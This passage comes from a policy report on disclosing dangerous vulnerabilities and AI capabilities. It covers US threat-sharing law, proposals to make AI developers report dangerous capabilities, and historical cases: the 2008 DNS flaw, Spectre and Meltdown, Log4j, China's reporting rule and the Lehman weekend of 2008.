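These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. An indicator can be a security vulnerability or a method of exploiting one, even if nobody has used it. The pump developer could therefore tell the manufacturer and WaterISAC exactly how the attack works. A general warning that its model can break into most industrial equipment might not qualify, because it identifies no particular flaw. This makes the Act most useful for sharing the details that are most dangerous to spread. The AI laws don't cover those details or the general warning until somebody is hurt.

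The protection also depends on which agency the company tells. To get immunity from lawsuits for reporting to the federal government, a company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs. A company that reports directly to the NSA may keep the other protections but usually doesn't get the immunity.

Congress has let the Act lapse more than once since its original ten-year term ended in 2025, including in January (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*). A stopgap extended it until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, wants limits on the cybersecurity agency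 in return for renewal because he believes it has threatened free speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to approve the ten-year renewal (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will want more time to review it first. Some protection would remain. A 2002 law exempts information about critical infrastructure from freedom of information releases if a company volunteers it to Homeland Security and asks for protection. US antitrust agencies also said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Neither would help much if rivals agreed to delay a product or stop a line of research, because competition lawyers would be more suspicious of such an agreement than of a shared warning.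 Companies that want to pause together are at less legal risk if the government asks each of them separately.

In a memo on 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their rules on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to encourage voluntary sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to find ways of reducing the legal risk for companies that disclose flaws, though companies must still repair them, Stan reported. The memo could make companies less afraid of their regulators, but only an act of Congress can stop customers or shareholders from suing.

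### Should companies have to report a dangerous capability?

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that present law lets a company delay its report for most of the few months defenders have before rivals catch up. The companies in both 2026 cases came forward, but they are large, already work with the government, and gained some prestige from the findings. A company with a launch next week and nervous investors might not come forward. A duty would also create a dated record that would show how long the NSA had known about the encryption weaknesses.

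China requires companies to report software flaws to the government within two days, which is a precedent for making reports mandatory before harm occurs.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei came close to proposing a reporting duty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants federal law to require risk assessments and outside testing of the most advanced models, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The evaluators could see a dangerous capability at the same time as company staff, so a separate report might be unnecessary. OpenAI also asked Congress in September for mandatory rules based on models' capabilities, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release, according to *OpenAI asks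 Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Sacks had already attacked a bill Anthropic drafted to regulate models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. He wrote in an October post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (carried by 24/7 Wall St. in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

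The suspicion is reasonable when two market leaders ask for rules that they can afford more easily than their rivals. It applies most to advance approval of training, which could delay a small competitor for months. It applies much less to a duty to phone the government, because a start-up whose model can't do anything dangerous would have nothing to report. Sacks is also right that a fixed amount of computing power is a poor threshold for deciding which companies the rules cover. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold covers more ordinary companies, while better training methods let a dangerous model stay below it. California anticipated this problem, and its technology department is taking public comments on how SB 53 should define a frontier model and its developer.

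A trigger based on what a model can do would avoid both faults, but it would revive the complaint that definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Lawmakers could start from the thresholds that large developers already publish under SB 53, and require developers to report to a single federal office within a few days of a model crossing a threshold. Companies would understand the rule because they had written the thresholds themselves. They would also have a reason to set them high, so somebody outside the company would need to review them.

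John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A short reporting requirement fits that view better than a long list of banned capabilities. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly value SB 53 for producing evidence that later laws can use, and they want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The same reasoning supports asking for information about capabilities, which can arrive in time to prevent an incident.

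Requiring companies to report what they know may also discourage them from testing their models. A developer that never tests its model on pump controllers has no finding to report, while a competitor that does would bear all the cost and legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that report in good faith from lawsuits over the report. They would have to make testing compulsory to eliminate it, but testing costs far more than reporting a finding by phone, so Sacks's objection about small companies would regain much of its force.

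## Computer flaws kept secret until repaired: DNS in 2008, Spectre and Meltdown in 2018

Software and chip makers have long dealt with dangerous flaws that nobody has yet exploited, mostly without any legal duty to tell a government. They use coordinated disclosure, repairing a flaw before they publicise it. In 2008 this worked fairly well for a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, and US officials took part from early on. In 2017 the chip industry did the same for two processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, but the US government learned of them from the news.

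### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Art Manion described the practice to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018). He worked at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and companies handle flaws. The process usually has five steps:

1. The finder privately reports the flaw to the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
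2. The company checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. If other products contain the same fault, their makers join a closed group and promise secrecy.
4. The group agrees on a publication date. Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, normally allows 90 days.
5. On that date everyone releases the repair at once, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed.

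Manion considered the process largely settled when it involves one researcher and one company, but unsolved when it involves many companies. He would first tell whoever made the faulty part, then the companies that build on it. In rare cases he would also tell cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and their ISACs. Each addition makes a leak more likely, so he recommended shorter embargoes for larger groups. Some companies even limit which of their own staff are told. Google, for example, marked its response to Reptar, a later processor flaw, TLP:RED.

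### Dan Kaminsky and the DNS flaw

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as google.com into the numerical address of a computer. An internet provider's server looks up the address and stores the answer for a while. An attacker who gets a false answer into that store can send the provider's customers to a fake site. In 2008 the main protection was a random number attached to each request. A forged reply had to match that number, which had 65,536 possible values. Once the true answer arrived, the server sent no more requests for that name until the stored answer expired, so an attacker had few chances to guess.

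Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, was looking for a faster way to deliver video when he found a way to get almost unlimited guesses. An attacker could make a DNS server ask for names that don't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answer for any of them, so each name allowed another guess, and one correct guess could let the attacker redirect everything meant for Google. Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

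The fault was in the design of DNS, so nearly all DNS software had it. On 31 March engineers from companies including Cisco and Microsoft met US government staff at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. They agreed that servers should also send each question from a random port, or numbered channel. A forger would then have to guess the port, out of about 16,000, as well as the original number, which makes roughly a billion combinations. The change also hid the flaw, because it makes every kind of forged reply harder and so did not reveal how Kaminsky had obtained so many guesses.

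CERT/CC then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds (Faber, 2008, *Responsible Disclosure*). In the first, it gave no details and asked which companies had written their own DNS software. In the second, it sent the technical explanation and the timetable. The vendors released their patches together on 8 July, almost 16 weeks after CERT/CC first heard of the problem.

Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate in public for 30 days, until he explained the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August. Many disliked this. Administrators had to decide whether to alter a system their whole organisation depended on, and the patch did not work properly with some firewalls. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher, thought the announcement looked like the work of "someone with a vested interest". Kaminsky explained the flaw by phone to Dai Zovi and another sceptic, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano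 Security, and convinced both.

That call may have helped the secret get out. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who had read introductory material on DNS to prepare, posted a guess about the flaw. eWeek reported that Matasano, which knew the details, posted a confirmation on its blog. The company soon took the post down, but copies had spread. Working attack tools appeared two days later, and CERT/CC had confirmation of real attacks by 30 July.

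The 13 days between patch and leak helped, though less than Kaminsky had hoped. In Faber's sample of home users, the share still vulnerable fell from 70 to 47 percent over the first weekend. Among organisations' own servers, the share fell more slowly, from 62 percent to about 25 percent after a month, so roughly half were probably still vulnerable when the details leaked. Faber concluded that the long private phase had added little risk and that the planned 30 days would have been enough. The second conclusion is optimistic, since about a quarter of the servers in the sample were still vulnerable by then.

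The flaw was also harder to keep secret than it seemed. Dark Reading's *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, worked it out 51 hours after the July announcement. De Boer kept quiet, but a criminal with the same skill could have worked it out and kept quiet too.

### Who knew about Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will need next and doing that work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can recover passwords or encryption keys by measuring how quickly the processor fetches different pieces of data. Cloud companies were most at risk because unrelated customers run programs on the same machine.

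Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). The usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on 30 August. AMD told Congress that Google extended it first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, according to *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018).

Fewer than ten companies took part in the original June disclosure, according to a letter from House lawmakers quoted by Defense Daily. The group then grew based on who could make repairs. Within ten days, Arm told the chipmakers that license its technology but design their own processors, because it could not tell whether their designs had the flaw. Joyce Kim, Arm's chief marketing officer, testified that customers using Arm's finished designs heard only in January (*Testimony of Joyce Kim*, 2018). Intel told computer makers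 and cloud providers once it had repairs for them to test. Microsoft gave several antivirus companies a few weeks' notice so that their products would not clash with its update.

Some people were left out by accident. Google's own incident response team heard nothing for 45 days, because Project Zero avoids giving Google a head start. Project Zero's email asked the chipmakers to tell everyone who needed to know, but they apparently assumed that Google already knew, according to TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). Developers of Linux, which runs much of the cloud, fared worse. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, said that some of them heard only rumours, and not until 25 October. eWeek reported that Intel then dealt separately with the companies that distribute Linux, although those companies normally prepare security fixes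 together.

### Why the US government was not told

In January 2018 a House committee asked seven companies to explain the embargo. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of them had told CERT/CC or US-CERT in advance. US-CERT was the Homeland Security team that issued federal warnings before CISA took over the job. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator said the NSA hadn't known about the flaws either.

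Google replied that it leaves such decisions to the owner of the flawed product. Intel (2018) said in its letter that it had disclosed the flaws only to companies that could help protect users, had seen no sign of attacks, and had planned to brief governments before 9 January. It gave no date for those briefings.

US-CERT was unprepared to advise people who had affected processors, which was its job, although Intel was right that it could not have repaired the processors itself. It first pointed readers to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told them to install updates instead. The first advice was close to the truth, since Manion said that most of the flaws would need new hardware to be fully fixed, but a hospital could not have acted on it that week. A few days' notice would have given US-CERT time to prepare more useful advice.

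The committee had also asked whether Intel studied the effect of the embargo on sectors such as healthcare and energy. Intel answered that industrial control systems rarely run unfamiliar code and were probably at low risk. It did not discuss the ordinary office computers that hospitals also depend on. Intel wrote that attackers could not exploit the flaws remotely, whereas Manion told senators that a malicious website could attack a visitor's browser. Both statements rest on the fact that the attacker's code has to run on the victim's machine. But browsers routinely run code from unfamiliar websites, so Intel's wording was too reassuring.

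A better argument for companies' caution is that they sell to many governments, which also regulate them, and a company that warns one must explain itself to the rest. A government might also use the flaw for spying. Manion suggested choosing governments that could be trusted to keep the embargo and use the information only for defence. Microsoft already had a programme that gave qualifying governments five days' notice of flaws, but the chip flaws became public six days before the planned date, so that notice would have come a day late.

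Fear of leaks is a weaker reason. Manion knew of no premature disclosure by US-CERT or its sister teams at Homeland Security, and of only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, in 30 years and tens of thousands of cases.

### The Chinese companies inside the embargo

The government's exclusion looked worse when the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had warned Chinese companies early. *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, the version of the report carried by Fox Business, named the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud computing provider Alibaba. Senator John Thune, who chaired the commerce committee, later said the committee had confirmed that Huawei also knew before the public, according to CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*.

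Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that the Chinese government knew of Intel's conversations with its Chinese partners, because it monitors such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had passed on the information "speculative and baseless", and Lenovo said a secrecy agreement covered the information. Security researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused the warning.

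Intel had a sound reason to tell Lenovo, whose customers needed updates and could get advice from the company on the first day. Even Thune said Huawei's involvement was "perhaps necessary". Excluding Chinese manufacturers would have exposed their customers, many of them outside China. But if Williams was right, China's government had months to prepare attacks or defences while America's had none, and Intel could have reduced that imbalance by calling Homeland Security.

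### What ended the secret

The chipmakers' secret lasted 216 days from Horn's report, and no member of the group seems to have deliberately revealed it. Some of the repair work had to happen in public, because anyone can read proposed changes to Linux. Earlier in 2017, researchers at Graz University of Technology had published a patch for a less serious flaw. In the autumn they saw engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pressing Linux's developers to adopt it, sometimes without saying why. Amazon found that a version of the patch made some operations take about five times as long, but still wanted every Linux user to have it. The Graz team concluded that the companies were secretly repairing a much worse flaw. On 3 December the team proved that the Meltdown attack worked, according to *Inside the semiconductor industry's meltdown*, a Bloomberg reconstruction published by the Daily Herald.

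Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology had reached a similar result in late November by testing an idea from a July blog post by the researcher Anders Fogh. The Cyberus and Graz teams both told Intel, which took more than a week to reply that others had found the flaw first. Intel told the Graz researchers that, counting Spectre, theirs was the fourth report within months, according to Wired (quoted in Gruber, 2018).

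Fogh explained the coincidence in cyber.wtf's *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He compared processor research to mapping unknown territory. Everyone starts from the same published map, so people tend to explore the same places next. Research on cache leaks went back to about 2005, and by 2017 several groups had nearly reached the edge of what was known.

On 1 January python sweetness' blog post *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (2018) inferred from the Linux changes, and similar ones in Windows, that an embargoed flaw affected almost all modern processors. Readers of the NSA's advice would draw conclusions in much the same way in December 2026. The Register, a technology news site, published a story on 2 January. By then AMD had said publicly that its processors block "speculative references" to protected data, which showed experts where to look.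 A doctoral student in Amsterdam was already claiming to have a working attack, according to Techdirt's *A Major Security Vulnerability Has Plagued 'Nearly All' Intel CPUs For Years* (2018). Google and the chipmakers went public on 3 January. After seven months of cooperation, Intel and AMD issued separate statements that afternoon, and Intel had not consulted its partners on the wording.

The number of companies seems to have mattered less than these clues. In 2008 CERT/CC brought in about 150 vendors over 14 weeks, apparently without a leak. The DNS details got out only after Kaminsky had told people who had no part in the repair. A larger group carries more risk, but the DNS vendors kept the secret for half as long as the chipmakers did, and they had chosen a patch that disguised its purpose. Manion thought a case as large as Spectre and Meltdown was unlikely to stay secret through a long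 embargo, and noted that public clues had begun to appear in November. The companies could have warned US-CERT and smaller operators when those clues appeared, since by then secrecy was giving less protection each week.

### The operators who were left out

Smaller cloud companies complained that the embargo had helped their largest competitors. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could announce almost immediately that their cloud customers were largely protected. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, a smaller provider owned by Samsung, said others had a six-month head start and "we're scrambling". DigitalOcean told customers on 3 January that Intel's embargo had "significantly limited" its ability to understand the effects, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*. DigitalOcean was still testing a repair on 19 January, and Rackspace, a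 much larger company, had several teams working on one later that month. The chief executive of Atlantic.net, another small provider, told All About Circuits that most companies outside the top group probably heard just after Christmas.

Intel replied in its letter that telling more companies would probably not have made it faster to develop or install repairs, and would have made a leak more likely. This is convincing for development, because a small cloud company cannot rewrite Intel's internal code, but much less so for installation. Operators had to test the updates, restart thousands of machines and perhaps buy more, since some workloads slowed by as much as 30 percent. Intel had given certain customers early notice so that they could test, which suggests it knew preparation helped.

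In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, argued that late notice to companies that must test patches "can significantly increase the risks". The first updates partly support them. Intel's updates made some computers unstable, one of Microsoft's stopped some AMD machines from starting, and another accidentally let any user of Windows 7 take complete control of the computer. But Intel and Microsoft had known about the flaws for months, so time alone did not prevent mistakes. Independent testers might have caught some of them.

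As a reasonable compromise, Intel could have sent operators a vague notice in early December, telling them to keep engineers free in the second week of January and to expect restarts and slower machines. In its first message to DNS vendors, CERT/CC had likewise asked for help without describing the flaw. Intel's notice would have been another clue to the flaws, but the Linux patches had already revealed more.

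Arm changed its practice within months. When researchers found a fourth variant in 2018, Arm gave affected customers about a month's notice and sent its chief architect to brief Homeland Security before publication. Senator Maggie Hassan wanted to require government suppliers to report flaws promptly, while Thune hoped companies would improve without a law, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018).

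### Where the comparison with AI fails

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody owns the faulty product and can repair it. This assumption still holds for each flaw that a model such as Mythos finds, but not for the model's ability to find flaws. Anthropic can limit access to its own model but cannot remove the same ability from a competitor's, and after software makers repair every flaw that one model has found, the next model can find more.

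A government that keeps an AI capability secret has no obvious point at which to disclose it, because the defensive work is spread over thousands of organisations. The DNS vendors, by contrast, could publish when their patch was ready. A government would do better to set a disclosure date at the start, as Project Zero does, and to require a stated reason for any extension.

Rivals may also make the same discovery sooner. AI developers train their models on much of the same published research, so Fogh's explanation probably applies even more strongly to them than to a few university teams. Planning for seven months of secrecy, as the chipmakers did, would be optimistic.

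The rule for choosing whom to tell is the hardest part to copy for AI. Intel could limit early notice to companies able to help repair its processors. If a model can help a novice make a dangerous biological virus, no manufacturer can issue a patch. Hospitals, vaccine makers, laboratories and border officials could each reduce the harm a little, so all have a fair claim to an early warning.

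## The Log4j flaw of 2021

In December 2021 CISA had to warn almost every organisation with a computer network about a flaw in Log4j, and it did so mostly in public. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep a record of events. If an attacker could get a program to record specially written text, for example by entering it as a user name, Log4j might fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of products, and the volunteers who maintained it had no list of who used it.

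### From a private email to open attacks

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). President Biden had ordered the creation of the board, a group of officials and industry experts, to study major cyber incidents much as investigators study transport accidents. It traced the flaw to a feature that the volunteers accepted from a contributor in 2013. Eight years later, events moved quickly:

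- **24 November 2021:** An engineer at China's Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit body that supports Log4j. The email included a working demonstration of the attack.
- **29 November:** Apache's volunteers began reviewing a repair on the public website where they develop their code.
- **1 December:** Somebody began two days of what looked like tests of the engineer's demonstration. This is the earliest known use of the flaw.
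- **6 December:** Apache posted a trial version of the repair without a security warning.
- **9 December:** BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a partly obscured screenshot of an attack on the messaging service WeChat. The Alibaba engineer alerted Apache, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter.
- **10 December:** Apache released the official repair earlier than planned.

CISA learned of the flaw on 10 December, when it became widely known, according to The CyberWire's *CISA discusses progress on Log4shell (as other open-source vulnerabilities are reported)* (2022).

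Apache had judged an embargo impractical because so many products contained Log4j. That was realistic, but for ten days anyone who read the code changes could learn of the flaw, while the people who would have to install the fix had not been told. The board suspected that BoundaryX had worked out the attack from the trial version, but could not confirm this. It advised developers to treat a publicly visible fix as disclosure of the flaw and to issue their warning as soon as the fix is visible.

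Five days after the flaw became public, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

### Thousands of people on a call

On Saturday 11 December, CISA's director, Jen Easterly, told organisations to find every internet-facing device that used Log4j, investigate every alert from those devices and install a firewall with rules that update automatically. In the same statement, CISA (2021) said it would hold a national call for operators of critical infrastructure on Monday afternoon.

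CISA made little attempt to control who joined. Masse (2021), a CISA adviser in Oregon, sent the telephone number and passcode to a state mailing list about three hours before the call, and anyone can still read the email in the list's archive. The invitation to a second call, which Masse sent on 17 December, began "Please share". AAAE, an association of airport executives, passed it on to airports in its *Security Policy Alert* (2021).

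CISA (2021) reported that nearly 5,000 people joined the second call, on 20 December. Officials told them to rehearse their plans for responding to an attack, keep enough security staff on duty over the holidays and open a line of communication with the government. None of this advice was secret or technically difficult. Its main value was probably in helping security managers persuade their employers to pay for staff over Christmas.

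CISA also worked with a smaller, closed group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it had set up that August to plan with industry. By the end of the year, the group's main partners were 15 large technology, security and infrastructure companies, according to CISA. Members gave the agency 17 analyses of the attacks days before publishing them, and exchanged evidence with officials in private channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some of the material never became public, but CISA could still use it to improve its advice.

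Members also found the information they received useful. Brad Arkin of Cisco told a Senate committee that it had helped his company understand the attacks others were seeing. He asked the government to keep such information at the lowest possible classification, because he couldn't make full use of a warning he couldn't share with the rest of Cisco (Federal News Network, *Officials say Log4j response proves out promise of new public-private partnership*).

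### A public list and a deadline

Most organisations did not know which of their programs contained Log4j. On 13 December CISA opened a public list of affected products on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The list drew on work by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont and the Dutch cyber agency, and anyone could propose an addition. A hospital administrator who had never heard of Log4j could look up the hospital's appointment software by name. CISA later identified more than 2,800 commercial products that used Log4j, according to PubKGroup's *Log4j Vulnerability Not Leading to Much Visible Damage… Yet*.

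On 17 December CISA made its advice mandatory for federal civilian agencies. *ED 22-02* (2021), an emergency directive, gave them until 5 pm on 23 December to identify every system that accepted data from the internet and check its software against the public list. They had to update, protect or disconnect anything affected, and assume that attackers had already broken in. By 28 December they had to report each affected product and what they had done about it. They also had to ask CISA to add any product missing from the list, which made the list more useful to everyone else.

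The directive did not bind private companies. But in January the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, threatened to pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data from the flaw. The review board heard anecdotal reports that the threat prompted many companies to act. It concluded that regulators should use their powers to support CISA's advice.

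CISA (2021) issued the joint advisory on 22 December with the FBI, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Germany had already published its own warning on 10 December, Switzerland on 12 December and EU bodies on 15 December, so the advisory was more useful as a single set of instructions agreed by all five countries than as a first warning. The other governments did not need to wait for the United States because their experts could examine Log4j's code themselves, whereas European officials could not examine the encryption findings themselves in December 2026.

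### What the review board found

The board published its review on 11 July 2022, after contacting nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers seemed to have used the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

The briefings may have helped, but the evidence is thin. Many organisations did not record or report attacks through Log4j. One security company told the board that it had investigated several ransomware cases involving the flaw. In January, Easterly was unsure whether early repairs had worked or attackers were waiting to act. She pointed out that the 2017 break-in at Equifax, a credit reporting company, had exploited a flaw found six months earlier.

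Many of the people the board interviewed valued CISA as a trusted source, and some said the collaborative was important in getting information shared. They also complained of too much advice. Researchers kept finding new flaws in Log4j, and Apache released four upgrades in 18 days, so a team that had just finished one round of repairs often had to start again. Social media accounts sometimes published information before official sources did. CISA passed on some outside advice without checking it and asked readers to verify it themselves. Doing so was defensible in the first few days, though a small organisation would have struggled to do the checking.

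Responding to the flaw took a lot of staff time even where no attacker got in. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Organisations postponed other work, including repairs to other flaws, and the board worried that exhausted security staff would leave the profession. AI models that find serious flaws by the hundred could add to this strain. Few of those flaws will be as widespread as Log4j, but two or three such emergencies in the same month would need the same staff.

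The organisations that coped best already knew what software they ran. For those that didn't, officials had been promoting the software bill of materials, a list of a product's components. The board asked groups representing organisations that used these lists, and none reported having found Log4j with one. The lists often left out version numbers, and their formats varied too much for computers to search them reliably.

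The board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. According to ASIS International's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*, Apache president David Nalley told the Senate in February 2022 that, more than a month after the fix, users were still downloading the unpatched software 10,000 times an hour.

### China's two-day reporting rule

The Alibaba engineer followed the usual practice and reported the flaw to the people who could fix it. This seems to have got Alibaba into trouble in China. Under regulations the country issued in July 2021, a company that finds a flaw in its products must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the company must also tell that supplier immediately, according to Garrigues' *China sets new rules*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity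 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the two-day deadline.

On 22 December 2021 a Chinese newspaper, 21st Century Business Herald, reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry would reconsider the suspension after six months, depending on the company's internal reforms, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021). The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, noted in *Apache Log4j bug* that the ministry had made no public statement about the penalty and that its cost to Alibaba was hard to estimate.

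The ministry said in December 2021 that it had heard about the flaw from a third party. In July 2022 an official at China's embassy in Washington told the review board that Alibaba had phoned the ministry on 13 December. Both statements can be true if the third party told the ministry before Alibaba did. The official also called Alibaba's discovery "worthy of recognition", but would not answer further questions. The board could not confirm that the ministry had punished the company, or establish why it would have done so. If the two-day rule applied because Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, the call was 17 days late.

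If Alibaba had met the deadline, the ministry would have known of the flaw by 26 November, two weeks before the official repair. Other countries worry about what the Chinese state does with such early notice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, exploits flaws that people submit to the government. The information may reach intelligence services through an intermediate body that companies report to and whose members include those services and the military, according to an interview with The World (2024) about a study of the law. It is as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA, which then ran the database together with the CIA and NSA.

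The commission advises the US Congress on the threat from China, so it is hardly neutral, and the Log4j case provides no evidence of abuse. The review board examined classified information and found no sign that hackers working for China or anyone else had used the flaw before 9 December. The rule also has a defensive purpose. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that it encourages companies to reward people who report flaws. A government that learns of flaws early can also warn its own hospitals and banks.

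Still, the board had good reason to fear that punishing Alibaba would discourage other researchers from telling foreign developers about flaws. The regulations also forbid publishing flaws during "major national events" without permission from the Ministry of Public Security, which could extend how long the state knows about a flaw before users do.

Foreign governments could make much the same complaint about the proposal to let the NSA see AI companies' results first. The United States has a published process for deciding whether to reveal flaws its agencies know about, but it keeps most of the individual decisions secret. Other countries would more readily accept a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities if the reports went first to an agency that does not spy.

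### Why CISA could be so open

Log4j had no customer list, so officials could not have known whom to invite to a closed meeting. An open call let organisations decide for themselves whether they were affected, and an airport association could forward the invitation without asking permission. The public list improved because outsiders could correct it. The bank chiefs at the Mythos meeting had no comparable way to help banks that were not invited.

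CISA could hold such an open call because the flaw was already public. By the first call, attackers had been using the flaw for days and Apache had released a repair, so a hacker who dialled in would have learned little. If CISA had held the same call on 25 November, the day after the engineer's email, it would have told thousands of strangers where to look for a flaw that nobody could yet repair.

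Claude Mythos was also public knowledge in the week of the bank meeting, so officials could have held an open call to advise banks, water utilities and hospitals on installing many updates quickly. An open call would have suited the December encryption warning less well, because somebody would have asked whether the P-256 curve was safe, and a refusal to answer would have been another clue. Officials could still have read out prepared advice and taken written questions, which would have given them time to consider what each answer would reveal.

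The United States has since lost some of the capacity it had in 2021. In its *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023), the Cyber Safety Review Board asked for the authority and resources to make it "built to last". In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The dismissals interrupted the board's investigation of Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative outlasted the board, but CISA, which runs it, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. Another telephone call for 5,000 people would be easy to hold, but CISA now has fewer of the experienced staff needed to check thousands of products and answer companies' questions through the holidays.

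## The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009

CISA could let thousands of strangers join its Log4j calls because attackers already knew about the flaw. A warning about a weak bank, however, can itself cause the bank to fail. Banks borrow money that depositors and lenders can withdraw at short notice, and lend it out for years. If people hear that a bank may fail, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do. The bank must then sell assets quickly at low prices, and may collapse even if it would otherwise have survived. In 2008, US officials held their most important discussions in private because they feared such runs. The following spring, they tried to restore confidence by naming the largest banks and publishing their weaknesses.

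### Lehman Brothers, 12 to 14 September 2008

Lehman Brothers was an investment bank that financed its large property investments partly with overnight loans. After a rival, Bear Stearns, nearly failed in March 2008, officials worried that Lehman would be next. They did not know who would lose money if it failed, because Lehman did not publish who was on the other side of its derivatives contracts (agreements whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). They did not find out how much damage a run on Lehman would do, because they feared that investigating would cause one. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were "very reluctant" to request the agreements behind the contracts, for fear of sending a "huge negative signal", according to *September 2008*, the chapter on Lehman by the FCIC, the official inquiry into the crisis. They thought that even forming an industry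 group to study the problem could "spook the market".

By Wednesday 10 September, the New York Fed had drafted a plan to gather the big banks that dealt with Lehman and have them pay for a rescue. According to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), an investigation for the bankruptcy court, the bankers would get at most two hours' notice, to reduce the risk of leaks. Officials would decide beforehand how much the New York Fed might lend but would not tell the bankers.

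Twelve chief executives came to the New York Fed that Friday evening. Executives from Lehman and its possible buyers, Bank of America and Barclays, were absent. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked the bankers to make a sale possible or, failing that, to help contain the damage. He told them that "not one penny" would come from the government. The New York Fed's top lawyer, Thomas Baxter, told Valukas that this public position was a bargaining strategy. Christopher Cox, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought most of the bankers had probably assumed so and were surprised when no money appeared. But Paulson told Valukas he had concluded that the government lacked the authority to put capital into a failing firm. The bankers had to decide how much to risk without knowing whether Paulson's refusal was a bargaining tactic or a legal limit.

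Lehman opened its books, and over the weekend the banks agreed to provide at least $20 billion to help Barclays buy the firm. The sale then failed over a guarantee. Lehman's trading partners needed assurance that somebody would pay its debts until the sale was complete, and the New York Fed wanted Barclays to promise this, as JPMorgan had for Bear Stearns. British rules required Barclays' shareholders to vote on the guarantee first, which would take weeks, and Lehman had only until Monday.

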